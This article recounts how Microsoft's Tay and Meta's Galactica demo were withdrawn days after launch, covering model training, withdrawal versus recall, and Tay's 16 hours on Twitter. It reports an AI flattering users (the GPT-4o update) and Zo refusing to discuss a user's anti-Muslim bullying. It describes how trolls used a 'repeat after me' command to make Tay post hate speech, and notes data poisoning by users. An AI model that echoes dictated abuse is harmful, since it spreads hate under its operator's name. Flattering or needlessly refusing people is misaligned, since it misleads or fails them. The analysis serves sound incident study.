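# Microsoft Tay and Meta Galactica: two public AI launches withdrawn within days

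## What it means to launch an AI system and take it back

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down about 16 hours later. It wrote like a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft meant it to learn from the people who talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft apologised for the posts, as IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

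Galactica was a language model for science that Meta trained on material including 48 million scientific papers. Meta opened a public demonstration in November 2022 and closed it on 17 November, its third day. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) attributes the closure to an outcry over text that sounded plausible but was factually wrong.

Both companies could take their systems offline at will. How much of the launch this undid depended on whether the system had learned anything from its users and whether anyone else had a copy.

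### Chatbots and language models

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation. Some older chatbots pick their replies from a list that a person wrote. Most recent ones run on a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next. An article in The Conversation, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, likens the training to a fill-the-blank guessing game. The program guesses a word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, so that the right word becomes slightly more likely next time. After enough rounds, the model can write. It calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. When someone types a question, the model continues the text from there, and that continuation is the answer.

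Nothing in that loop compares the continuation with the facts. An invented reference has the same form as a real one (a surname, a year, a likely title), so a model that has learned the form can produce either. Such output is usually called a hallucination, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as factual. Good training text does not prevent hallucinations. On the page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, Galactica's developers admitted that training on a high-quality academic corpus had not stopped them, especially on less-cited scientific concepts.

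After this first training, the model is called a base model. It continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Companies usually add that training before they offer a chatbot to the public. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this. OpenAI first trains the base model on examples of ideal answers. It then scores answers the model writes and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

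### Systems that learn from their users

A developer can freeze a model's weights before launch. The model still responds to what a user types, because it generates text by continuing the conversation, and a persistent user can change its responses considerably within one conversation. This effect doesn't carry over to the next user, whose conversation starts from the same weights.

Other systems learn from users, so what one person types changes what the system later writes to somebody else. According to IBTimes UK, Microsoft advertised Tay on its website with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Developers have good reasons to want this, since paid workers are expensive and the conversations they write may not resemble what the public wants to talk about. The drawback is that everyone who talks to the system also helps train it a little.

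Ju, Xu and colleagues, all at Meta, tried to measure how much trolls harm a model that learns from users in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They trained a classifier to sort messages into safe and unsafe, using 200 messages labeled by simulated users. Its error rate was 4% when all the users were honest and 31% when half the data came from "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers then dropped every user whose labels disagreed too often with the model's predictions, along with suspect messages from the remaining users, and the error rate fell to 12%.

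The same filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls sent only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. The training set was tiny and the trolls were artificial, so these percentages do not carry over to a public chatbot. But they show that a filter against clumsy sabotage can make things worse when the sabotage is careful. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) nonetheless describes Meta's plan to screen data user by user before its public chatbot of that name learned from it.

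A system can also learn from users after a delay, when its developer trains the next version on their feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, since users can favour agreeable replies. If so, the ratings could have this effect without any hostile users. The delay gave OpenAI a chance to examine the new version before release, but the company missed the fault.

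### Hosted services and published weights

Tay was a hosted service, meaning that it ran on Microsoft's servers and Twitter users reached it over the internet. The operator of a hosted service can watch how people use the system, change it, or switch it off. Once it is switched off, nobody outside can use it.

A developer can also publish a model's weights, which are a file of numbers. The largest version of Galactica has 120 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk. The smallest version, with 125 million weights, would fit on a phone. Running the largest version takes powerful hardware, but anyone with the hardware and the file can run it without the developer's involvement.

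A company can take an AI system offline by closing the website that hosts it, but this doesn't remove copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and the company may not know who has them. Meta released Galactica both as a demonstration on a website and as a model people could download. It disabled the demonstration, but The Conversation noted at the time that the model itself remained available.

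*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after launch: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over any copy that someone else downloads. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without telling anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers also can no longer detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Repairs are hard to deliver too. A host can correct its one running copy for all users at once, but downloaded copies keep working without the correction, so nobody has to install it.

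Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real barrier to casual users, though a determined person can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. They also describe services that give customers more access than a public website but less than a download. Customers can connect their own software to the model, or even retrain it for their needs, while the company keeps the weights and can still switch the service off.

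The permanence of published weights is also useful, because a researcher with a copy can repeat an experiment or audit the model years later, even if its maker has since withdrawn it.

### Withdrawal, rollback and recall

Withdrawing an AI system means ending public access to it after launch, either temporarily or permanently. Companies often don't say which. Microsoft wrote that it would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could anticipate malicious intent. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reproduces the notice in which Galactica's developers announced that they had "paused the demo for now".

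Shutting an AI system down entirely is the least selective response available to its host. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) places shutdown at the end of a range that starts with blocking particular users and continues through capping the number of requests, filtering outputs and forbidding certain uses. The paper addresses catastrophic risks, but the range suits less serious problems equally well. It does not suit models whose weights have been published, for which the paper calls such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

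A rollback replaces a new version of a system with the earlier one, so that the service continues. OpenAI did this after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT remained available throughout.

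A rollback requires an earlier version worth returning to. Tay and the Galactica demonstration were first launches, so neither had an earlier public version. A rollback has another weakness when a system learns from users. Restoring Tay to its state on the morning of the launch would have removed what users had taught it, but they could then have taught it the same things again.

Recall means getting back or disabling copies that other people already have. A carmaker can recall a faulty model because somebody keeps a register of owners and because owners cannot copy a car. Downloaded weights can be copied, and there is no register of who has them. Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot recall them.

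The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines both "withdrawal" and "recall." Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a withdrawal is a measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to return, take out of service or disable a system that deployers already have. The 2026 amendments, marked in artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 3*, did not change either definition.

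Legal and everyday usage differ for hosted services. If a company switches off a chatbot that other businesses are using, most people would call that a withdrawal, but it fits the legal definition of a recall because the company is taking a system that deployers already have out of service. A member of the public who chats with the system for fun is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from the term. Both definitions also depend on what a measure is meant to achieve, so a developer that asked everyone to delete a published model could be attempting a recall in the legal sense even if nobody complied.

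The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that has published its model's weights could remove its own download page and ask other sites to do the same, but it could not delete the copies on private disks.

### Who finds the faults

Developers look for faults before launch, sometimes with a red team, a group that searches a system for weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such testing will miss things, partly because people use AI models in more ways than any tester can cover, and because some kinds of misuse appear only once a system interacts with outsiders and other software.

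One precaution is a staged release, in which the developer opens the system to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue. This works only if the early group encounters the fault and recognises it as one. OpenAI first tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. If a developer publishes a model's weights, staging ends once a member of the public downloads them, because the developer cannot undo that step.

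After launch, everyone who uses an AI system tests it. The adversarial public consists of people outside the developer who use a new system to make it fail. Some of them want to cause offence, and getting a chatbot to post abuse is more satisfying to them when it posts under a large company's name. Many of the users who targeted Tay were in this group.

Others want to expose a fault. Gizmodo reported that Galactica generated a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. People make such requests to find out whether a system will supply evidence for any claim, and to warn others if it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained of people "casually misusing" the demonstration. The testers can fairly reply that real users also arrive with false beliefs and ask leading questions.

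Users who aren't trying to make a system fail run into its faults by accident. For example, a student might ask for sources and receive one that does not exist. In April 2025, ChatGPT users who asked for advice received flattery.

These people can be hard to tell apart because a log records what they typed but not why. Ju and colleagues paid workers to judge messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3. The workers rated 31% of the messages as poor, but only 42% of those, or about 13% of the total, as rude or inappropriate. The rest were off topic, nonsensical, mistaken or poor in some other way. A company that blamed trolls for every poor message would have overstated the number of rude or inappropriate ones more than twofold.

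A user's reason for making a request also affects what we can infer from a failure. A fault that ordinary users run into occurs in the system's intended use, and probably often. One that takes deliberate provocation may be rare in normal use, but it can still do damage if the output is public, as Tay's posts were, or if the method is easy to copy.

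## Tay in March 2016: how it worked and how users turned it to abuse

Microsoft built Tay because its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, had done well. It released XiaoIce in China in 2014 for people who wanted company more than help with a task. XiaoIce told jokes and ghost stories, recited poetry and commented on photographs of people's dogs. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a New York Times report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with it every day, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job.

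Sources disagree about how popular XiaoIce was. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that some 40 million people used it, while the technology site Ars Technica wrote that it had held more than 40 million conversations. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) gives 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations, figures from the head of the XiaoIce team. That is about 500 conversations per registered user. Ars Technica's figure would mean only about two, so the 40 million probably counts people. Lee did not explain why his figure was twice the number of registered users.

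Lee wrote that this success made Microsoft wonder whether a similar chatbot would appeal to people in a very different culture, and that Tay was its first attempt to find out. The company aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes Microsoft's website, which described them as "the dominant users of mobile social chat services in the U.S."

Tay replied to people on Twitter and on two messaging apps, Kik and GroupMe. *Tay AI*, an entry in the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, lists other social networks where Microsoft launched it, including Facebook and Instagram, but Tay did not respond to anyone there.

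Twitter was the riskiest of these places. An offensive reply on Kik stayed in the conversation unless somebody shared it, but on Twitter anyone could publicly address Tay and read what it posted, under an account that Microsoft had promoted as its own. Lee called Twitter the logical place to reach a massive group of users. XiaoIce had found its users mainly on Weibo and WeChat, which Neff and Nagy describe as less public.

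### What Microsoft disclosed about the design

Microsoft never published Tay's code or a technical description of it. Outsiders know about Tay only from the company's website, a few interviews with staff, and Tay's posts.

According to the website, Tay relied mainly on anonymised public data, which its developers had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Fortune's *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported on launch day that improvisational comedians had helped write further material. Microsoft did not say which public data it had used, or how many of Tay's lines came from the comedians.

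The best clue to how Tay picked a reply comes from another chatbot, XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy explain that both chatbots could store and search "conversation scenarios". If someone asks about the weather, for example, the program can look up how people answered similar questions online, rank the possible answers and send the top one. The XiaoIce team said its scenarios covered 51% of common conversations. However, Neff and Nagy had not examined either chatbot's code, and they do not try to explain how Tay worked internally.

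Other people guessed at how Tay worked. An anonymous blog commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay early on called it a search engine and denied that it was AI. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, a blog post about Tay's training data, thought Tay probably ran on a recurrent neural network, a type of language model common at the time. A search program mostly posts sentences that somebody has already written, so it can repeat a vile sentence in its store word for word. A language model can also reproduce its training text, but it can compose new sentences too, including offensive ones.

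Tay could also read horoscopes, tell jokes and play Two Truths and a Lie. Users could send it a selfie and receive what Microsoft advertised as "fun but honest comments".

Microsoft had taken some precautions. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). Ars Technica found that it gave safe, canned answers on certain topics, such as Eric Garner, a black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. But WGBH noted in *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) that developers usually stop a chatbot from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. These reports are compatible, because a vulgarity filter does not block praise of Hitler that contains no swearing, and canned answers cover only the topics that developers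 chose in advance.

It is unclear whether Tay learned from its users. Microsoft advertised that it did, but the slogan about Tay getting smarter continued with "so the experience can be more personalized for you", which could mean that Tay adapted to each user separately. If so, one person's abuse need not have affected anyone else's conversation. A spokeswoman also told a reporter that what Tay learned would "inform future products", which suggests that the learning would happen later, in Microsoft's laboratories. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) accepts that Microsoft built Tay to incorporate users' text, but objects to calling this "learning".

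### The "repeat after me" command

Tay's offensive posts included Holocaust denial, praise for Hitler, a call for a race war, conspiracy theories blaming Jews for the 11 September 2001 attacks, and a sexual insult aimed at the video game designer Zoe Quinn. Users could get such posts most easily by dictating the text to Tay.

flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post by the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, sets out the steps. A user wrote "repeat after me". Tay answered that it would do its best. The user wrote something offensive, and Tay posted the same words. The user could then take a screenshot of the last message alone and pass it round as Tay's opinion.

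The "repeat after me" command also bypassed whatever restraint Tay had. BuzzFeed News reproduced an exchange in which a user tried to provoke an antisemitic remark and Tay avoided the subject, but then made the remark when the user tried "repeat after me". Neff and Nagy report that in another case a user asked Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan that neo-Nazis use as a pledge, and it did.

On his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Cameron Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed how people found the command. He read the discussions of Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people who hold mainstream opinions. For nearly six hours they had trolled Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. Then a Twitter user found the command by accident. Five minutes later,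 somebody posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

Thomas at first believed that the dictated sentences also became part of Tay's vocabulary, so that it later used them on other people. He looked for examples, found none and withdrew the claim in an update to the post. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which copies an entry from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, makes the same claim. It states that users skewed Tay's data with the command and that Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent people, but it gives no example. Thomas's search does not disprove the claim, because he could see only part of what Tay had posted and Microsoft had deleted many of the worst posts.

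Nobody has published a count of the offensive posts that came from the command. Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always" dictation, but he published only a small sample, which he described as non-random. A reporter for The Verge, a technology site, searched Tay's posts and attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying, while Business Insider's reporter wrote "some — but not all". Thomas distrusted the pictures in the Business Insider article because they seemed to come from the trolls, who had good reason to leave out the request. The true share could be anywhere in the range these descriptions cover, but Ottenheimer and both reporters agree that the command mattered.

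It is also unclear why Tay had the command. BuzzFeed News described it as one of Tay's games. Thomas guessed that a programmer had added it as a fixed rule for testing and that nobody had removed it before the launch, because an instruction to repeat something seemed to him too abrupt for a system that makes conversation.

A reader then told Thomas that people had abused similar commands in chatrooms in the late 1990s. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), a follow-up on the same blog, Thomas inferred that Tay used rules from ALICE, a free chatbot of that period, or from a similar library. He found a public copy of ALICE's rules with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this", but only "repeat this" made the program echo the user. The entry for "repeat after me" produced a refusal to play word games, and when he tried the phrase on a working version of ALICE, it replied with three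 dots. The rules show that programmers had been writing such commands for years but, despite the post's title, do not show that Microsoft used these ones.

Thomas had not seen Tay's code and wrote that he might be wrong, but Ottenheimer cited his posts as "scientific proof".

Thomas argued that Microsoft should have found the command through ordinary quality checks, without any special effort to imagine what trolls might do. His criticism applies wherever the command came from. If it was a game, its developers knew about it and failed to consider what people would dictate, and if it was a leftover, they had lost track of what their program could do. In either case, a tester could have exposed the problem with two messages.

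### Offensive replies without the command

Tay also produced offensive posts that nobody had dictated. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a picture of clapping hands. Another user, after a dull conversation with Tay, asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge's article, preserved in the AI Incident Database, cites this as an example of a strange, unprompted remark. Thomas found the conversation in Google's saved copy of Twitter and confirmed that no command to repeat text came before the reply.

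Tay did not have to learn anything from users to produce some of these posts. It could circle a face in a photograph and put a message over it, and Smerity noted that it had only a small number of captions for faces. When users sent it pictures of Hitler, a caption that was harmless on a selfie could become a compliment to him.

The text replies are harder to explain. Three theories circulated within days of the launch, and no one had the data to choose between them.

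The most popular explanation was that users had taught Tay to be racist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), Tay first repeated what trolls told it and before long had "learned" to make such remarks without encouragement. Know Your Meme gives much the same account. Both accounts fit the order of events and Microsoft's description of Tay as a system that learned from its users. But neither source traces a phrase from one user's message to a later reply to someone else, which would be needed to show that Tay had learned it.

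Chatbots can learn abusive language from their users. Thomas quotes a programmer whose own chatbot began making racist remarks a day or two after he switched it on. Using the logs, he traced its anti-Asian remarks to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the chatbot running to see whether the racist remarks would stop, but months later it still made them occasionally. Microsoft had the same kind of logs for Tay and could have looked for the same pattern, but it published no analysis of them.

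Smerity proposed instead that Tay was "toxic" before any user talked to it. He showed that one seemingly witty reply was an exact copy of a tweet from a month earlier. He argued that most of the replies that drew attention were near copies of old tweets, and that Tay might not have learned from its users at all. On this theory, Microsoft had failed to clean its data, and trolls drew out abuse that the data already contained. Smerity's example shows that Tay could copy tweets, but the copied reply was not hateful, and he gave no count to support the wider claim.

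Thomas offered a third explanation for the remark about Gervais. He thought Tay had filled a sentence pattern with words it associated with each other, in this case Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and had put them in the wrong place. The same pattern could have produced a sentence in which Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity, and readers would have overlooked the clumsiness. If Thomas is right, Tay needed neither a troll nor a racist tweet in its data to produce this reply.

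All three theories could be true of different posts. Tay's answer about the Holocaust, for instance, might have come from a troll that afternoon or from a stranger's tweet years before. Microsoft could have found bad training data or a faulty sentence pattern before the launch by asking Tay a few thousand awkward questions. But to discover that users could teach it abuse, testers would have had to try teaching it some themselves.

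### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay's first post greeted the world, with a picture of a globe in place of one letter. Know Your Meme gives the time as 8:14 am, and *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from the Nigerian site TechCabal, gives it as 1:14 pm. The two times are the same moment in New York and Lagos.

| US Eastern time, 23 March | Time since launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 am | 0 | Tay posts its first message |
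| About 2:00 pm | Nearly 6 hours | A thread about Tay opens on 4chan's /pol/ board |
| About 7:50 pm | Over 11½ hours | A Twitter user discovers "repeat after me" |
| About 7:55 pm | Over 11½ hours | Someone posts instructions for the command on /pol/ |
| About midnight | Nearly 16 hours | Tay posts a goodbye and Microsoft shuts it down |

The times given for the discovery and the instructions assume that Thomas was using Pacific time. He listed them as 16:50 and 16:55 without naming a time zone. He probably meant Pacific, because he put the first thread on /pol/ at 11:00, and Know Your Meme puts it at about 2 pm Eastern, which is about 11 am Pacific.

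If that is right, Tay spent most of its day on Twitter before the command spread. The /pol/ thread attracted 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with Tay. Members of 8chan, a similar message board, joined in. According to BuzzFeed News, more and more users came to try it themselves as they saw that they could make Tay say almost anything.

Microsoft began deleting the worst posts while Tay was still running. Know Your Meme says only that the deletions continued through the day, and no source gives the hour they started. Deleting a post did not remove the screenshots users had already taken, and Tay kept posting in the meantime. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study, concludes that the deletions "did not suffice".

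Some people suspected that Microsoft's staff were also editing Tay's replies. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post noticed that Tay gave several users almost identical answers about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry that began in 2014. Tay told them that Gamergate was bad and all genders were equal. Ohlheiser took this as a sign that somebody had intervened during the day. Thomas saw the same kind of reply as evidence of a rule against trolling that Microsoft had written in advance.

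The canned answers about Eric Garner make Thomas's reading plausible, since Microsoft had evidently prepared for some topics. But the replies alone don't prove it, because an old rule and a new one would produce the same text. Either way, the protection was narrow. Tay still insulted Quinn, a chief target of Gamergate, and a rule that recognised the campaign's name would not necessarily recognise the names of its victims.

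Quinn posted a screenshot of the insult and blamed "content neutral algorithms". Other users started a campaign called #JusticeForTay and complained that Microsoft was censoring the chatbot.

Tay posted so fast that any repair was difficult. Neff and Nagy count about 93,000 tweets, while Smerity, Know Your Meme and New America all give more than 96,000. Over 16 hours, 96,000 posts is an average of 6,000 an hour, or 100 a minute, though traffic may well have been heavier in the evening, when more people knew about Tay. At the average rate, Tay would have posted about 60,000 times between the opening of the /pol/ thread and the shutdown, including about 24,000 times in the last four hours, after the instructions for the command appeared.

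No one has published the share of Tay's posts that were offensive. If it was only 1%, Tay would have published 60 offensive posts for every hour Microsoft left it online.

Smerity concluded that such a volume left little or no room for human oversight. That is true of the way Microsoft ran Tay, but someone who takes three seconds to read a post can read 1,200 in an hour, so five people could have kept up with the average rate. Reading posts after they appeared would not have prevented the harm, however. Reviewers would have had to approve every reply in advance, and Tay would have lost the instant answers that made it feel like a conversation. Microsoft could also have limited how often Tay posted, or required approval only for replies on risky subjects.

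At about midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep after "so many conversations today", and Microsoft took it offline. It stayed offline except for a brief accidental return a week later, and Microsoft eventually launched a different chatbot, Zo.

### Microsoft's account of the cause

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On Thursday 24 March, the company called Tay a machine learning project, said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", and said Microsoft was making adjustments (Ingram, 2016). This made the abuse sound like a normal stage in developing such a system. The same day, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson described "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

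On Friday 25 March, Lee published an apology. He wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering, studied Tay extensively with varied groups of users and stress-tested it under a range of conditions. After the team was comfortable with the results and opened Tay to more people, he wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack, and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

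Statt's *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* remarked that Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was. Most people who studied the episode assumed he meant "repeat after me", but he may have meant Tay's ability to learn from users, or both. The omission makes it hard to judge the tests. Lee gave no numbers for the studies and did not say whether anyone had tried to make Tay offensive. He said the stress tests were meant to make conversations with Tay a positive experience. Volunteers enjoying a chat have no particular reason to dictate Nazi slogans, so tests with that aim may not have shown how badly conversations could go.

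Good evidence supports part of Lee's story. People on 4chan and 8chan shared instructions, showed off their results and encouraged each other, and many of them plainly wanted to embarrass Microsoft. "Coordinated" describes the last four hours, when a working method was circulating, better than the afternoon, when by Thomas's account the same people were trying things at random. The discovery itself required no organisation, because one user happened to type the right phrase.

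The command also required no skill or cooperation, so one bored teenager could have used it to produce a post that seriously harmed the company. Because of the message boards, more people did this and the results spread faster. If Microsoft had removed the command before the launch, those people would have had only the other methods used that afternoon: leading questions, offensive photographs and persistence. These had already produced some material for screenshots, though Thomas thought them much less effective.

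Critics argued that Microsoft should have expected hostility. Caroline Sinders, a designer who works on online harassment, called a chatbot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw", and considered it a large oversight to put one on Twitter, which was notorious for harassment of women. Quinn wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people. Motherboard criticized Lee's apology for seeming to treat the abuse on Twitter as a surprise. The Future of Life Institute objected that much of the coverage blamed the users rather than the designers.

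Research available at the time supports the critics. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, who found that people tended to dominate chatbots, insult them and treat them as stupid. Other researchers reported in 2015 that people regularly used swear words and sexual language with chatbots. These users needed no encouragement from 4chan, so Microsoft could have predicted that many of Tay's users would be unpleasant without predicting the particular phrase they would exploit.

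Microsoft had reasonable grounds for confidence in Tay. It had more practical experience than most of its critics, having run the chatbot XiaoIce for well over a year. BuzzFeed News noted that similar chatbots in China and Japan had never caused a similar incident, and billions of conversations had passed without a public disaster.

XiaoIce's record in China is less reassuring on closer inspection. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether XiaoIce's success would carry over to a very different culture, so the company knew that its experience might not apply. The Chinese networks were also less public, so users had less of an audience for anything offensive they got XiaoIce to say. Neff and Nagy even write that the same code behaved well in China and became racist in front of American users, though they could not verify that the code was the same, and Tay's lines from comedians and its American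 data were certainly different. Still, the difference in audience is enough to explain why a weakness might have gone unnoticed for so long.

Ordinary Twitter users also disagreed about who was to blame. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and sorted them by theme. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the ugliness of the people it talked to, and several blamed millennials, the group it was meant to imitate. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction. The researchers found both views unsatisfying because the victim view ignores Tay's designers and the threat view ignores nearly everyone involved. They argue that Tay's behaviour came from the program and its users together.

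Lee's account is fair about who abused Tay but incomplete about why they succeeded. Hostile users chose the words for many of the worst posts, and Microsoft supplied a command that published whatever they wrote. A coordinated attack also does not explain some posts, such as the remark about Ricky Gervais, which came at the end of a fairly dull conversation with one person.

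## After Tay's shutdown: the accidental return, the successor and the lessons drawn

Microsoft kept Tay offline for six days. At about 3 am Eastern time on 30 March 2016, the chatbot started posting on Twitter again, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* (2016). Microsoft later said this was an accident.

### The accidental return

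One of the new posts described Tay smoking kush (cannabis) in front of the police. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter* also mentions swear words and the excuse "I blame it on the alcohol". Meyer (2016) noted in *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* that the racism and misogyny of the previous week did not return.

Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016) reports that Tay then went into a loop, tweeting at itself and instantly replying, over and over, with the words "You are too fast, please take a rest". Microsoft had presumably written that line for people who sent messages too quickly. If so, a safeguard against overload caused the loop, because the program treated its own replies as messages from a user who was sending them too quickly.

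Tay posted the line several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Twitter normally showed a reply only to people who followed both the sender and the recipient, but Tay was replying to itself, so all of its followers saw the replies.

Within minutes Microsoft took Tay offline again and made the account private. The company said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter during testing. NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter* adds that the activation happened while Microsoft was fixing the earlier problems. Silicon UK blames a researcher's error, but the statement it quotes does not mention a researcher.

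Later that day Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, opened the company's annual developer conference with a speech promoting chatbots. He acknowledged that Tay had not been good enough and said Microsoft was "back to the drawing board".

The loop looks like an ordinary software fault that a tester could have found by letting Tay answer its own messages. No source attributes it to hostile users.

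The return also shows that someone has to make sure a system stays off after it is shut down. Microsoft had stopped Tay from posting, but it still had the program, the Twitter account and a way of connecting them. Its engineers needed the program to repair it, but they could have tested it on an account with no followers, which would have kept the mistake inside the company. Making the real account private beforehand would have helped much less, because existing followers can still read a private account.

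### What the shutdown ended and what it left

Apart from a few minutes on 30 March, Tay never posted again after the shutdown, and nobody else could run it because Microsoft had never released the program.

Microsoft had less control over what Tay had already posted. It had probably hidden most of the tweets by making the account private. SiliconANGLE reported after the second shutdown that they were all gone, but Neff and Nagy give a total of about 93,000 tweets on the account at the end of April. Screenshots also survived, as they had the previous week. The technology site VentureBeat had already captured the post about cannabis, and SiliconANGLE quoted it from there.

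The press coverage stayed online too, and Tay's name became shorthand for this kind of failure. New America calls its short life "a parable of machine learning gone wrong". Gab, a social network popular with the far right, later launched a chatbot with Tay's name and profile picture. Microsoft still uses the story in its training material *Prepare for responsible AI*, which tells students that the company launched Tay "on X", a name Twitter adopted only in 2023.

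Microsoft promised to bring Tay back once it could anticipate malicious intent, but it never did. Lee's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), set no date and did not explain how the company would judge whether it was confident enough, so outsiders could not tell whether it was still trying. By September Nadella was describing Tay in the past tense, as a prototype. In December Microsoft released a different chatbot, Zo.

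Leith (2016), in *Leith on life*, a humorous column for the British magazine Prospect, argued that Microsoft owed it to the world to put Tay back online. He accepted that Tay's posts did not represent humanity, or even Twitter, because Tay was "a troll magnet", but he thought this made them useful. He reasoned that people who try to corrupt a chatbot want attention, so they will choose whatever they believe is most offensive. Researchers could therefore study what such people considered taboo by counting how many of the 96,000 tweets were racist, sexist, pornographic or violent.

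Leith's argument supports publishing the old posts more than it supports running Tay again. Microsoft could have given researchers the posts together with the messages that prompted them, after removing users' names. That would probably have shown how many of the offensive posts users had dictated and whether Tay had learned abuse from anyone. Researchers would have needed the prompts to tell whether a post was dictated by a user or copied from an old tweet in Microsoft's data. Leith's guess that the trolls had no political motive also needs checking, because many of them came from a message board known for far-right politics.

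### Zo and the blocking of whole subjects

Zo, like Tay, imitated a teenage girl. According to BuzzFeed News, it used the same underlying technology, though Microsoft described Zo's version as more evolved. Microsoft visibly changed where people could talk to the chatbot and what it would talk about.

Microsoft first released Zo only on the messaging app Kik, where conversations were private. Fortune (2016) called the reason unclear, but Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* later attributed the choice to Tay's public failure on Twitter. Microsoft later extended Zo to other services, including Twitter, so Kik was in effect the first step of a staged release.

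The company also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion. *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, a 2018 opinion piece in Quartz, describes how Zo responded to its writer, who had chatted with it periodically for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion, or gave one of many similar brush-offs.

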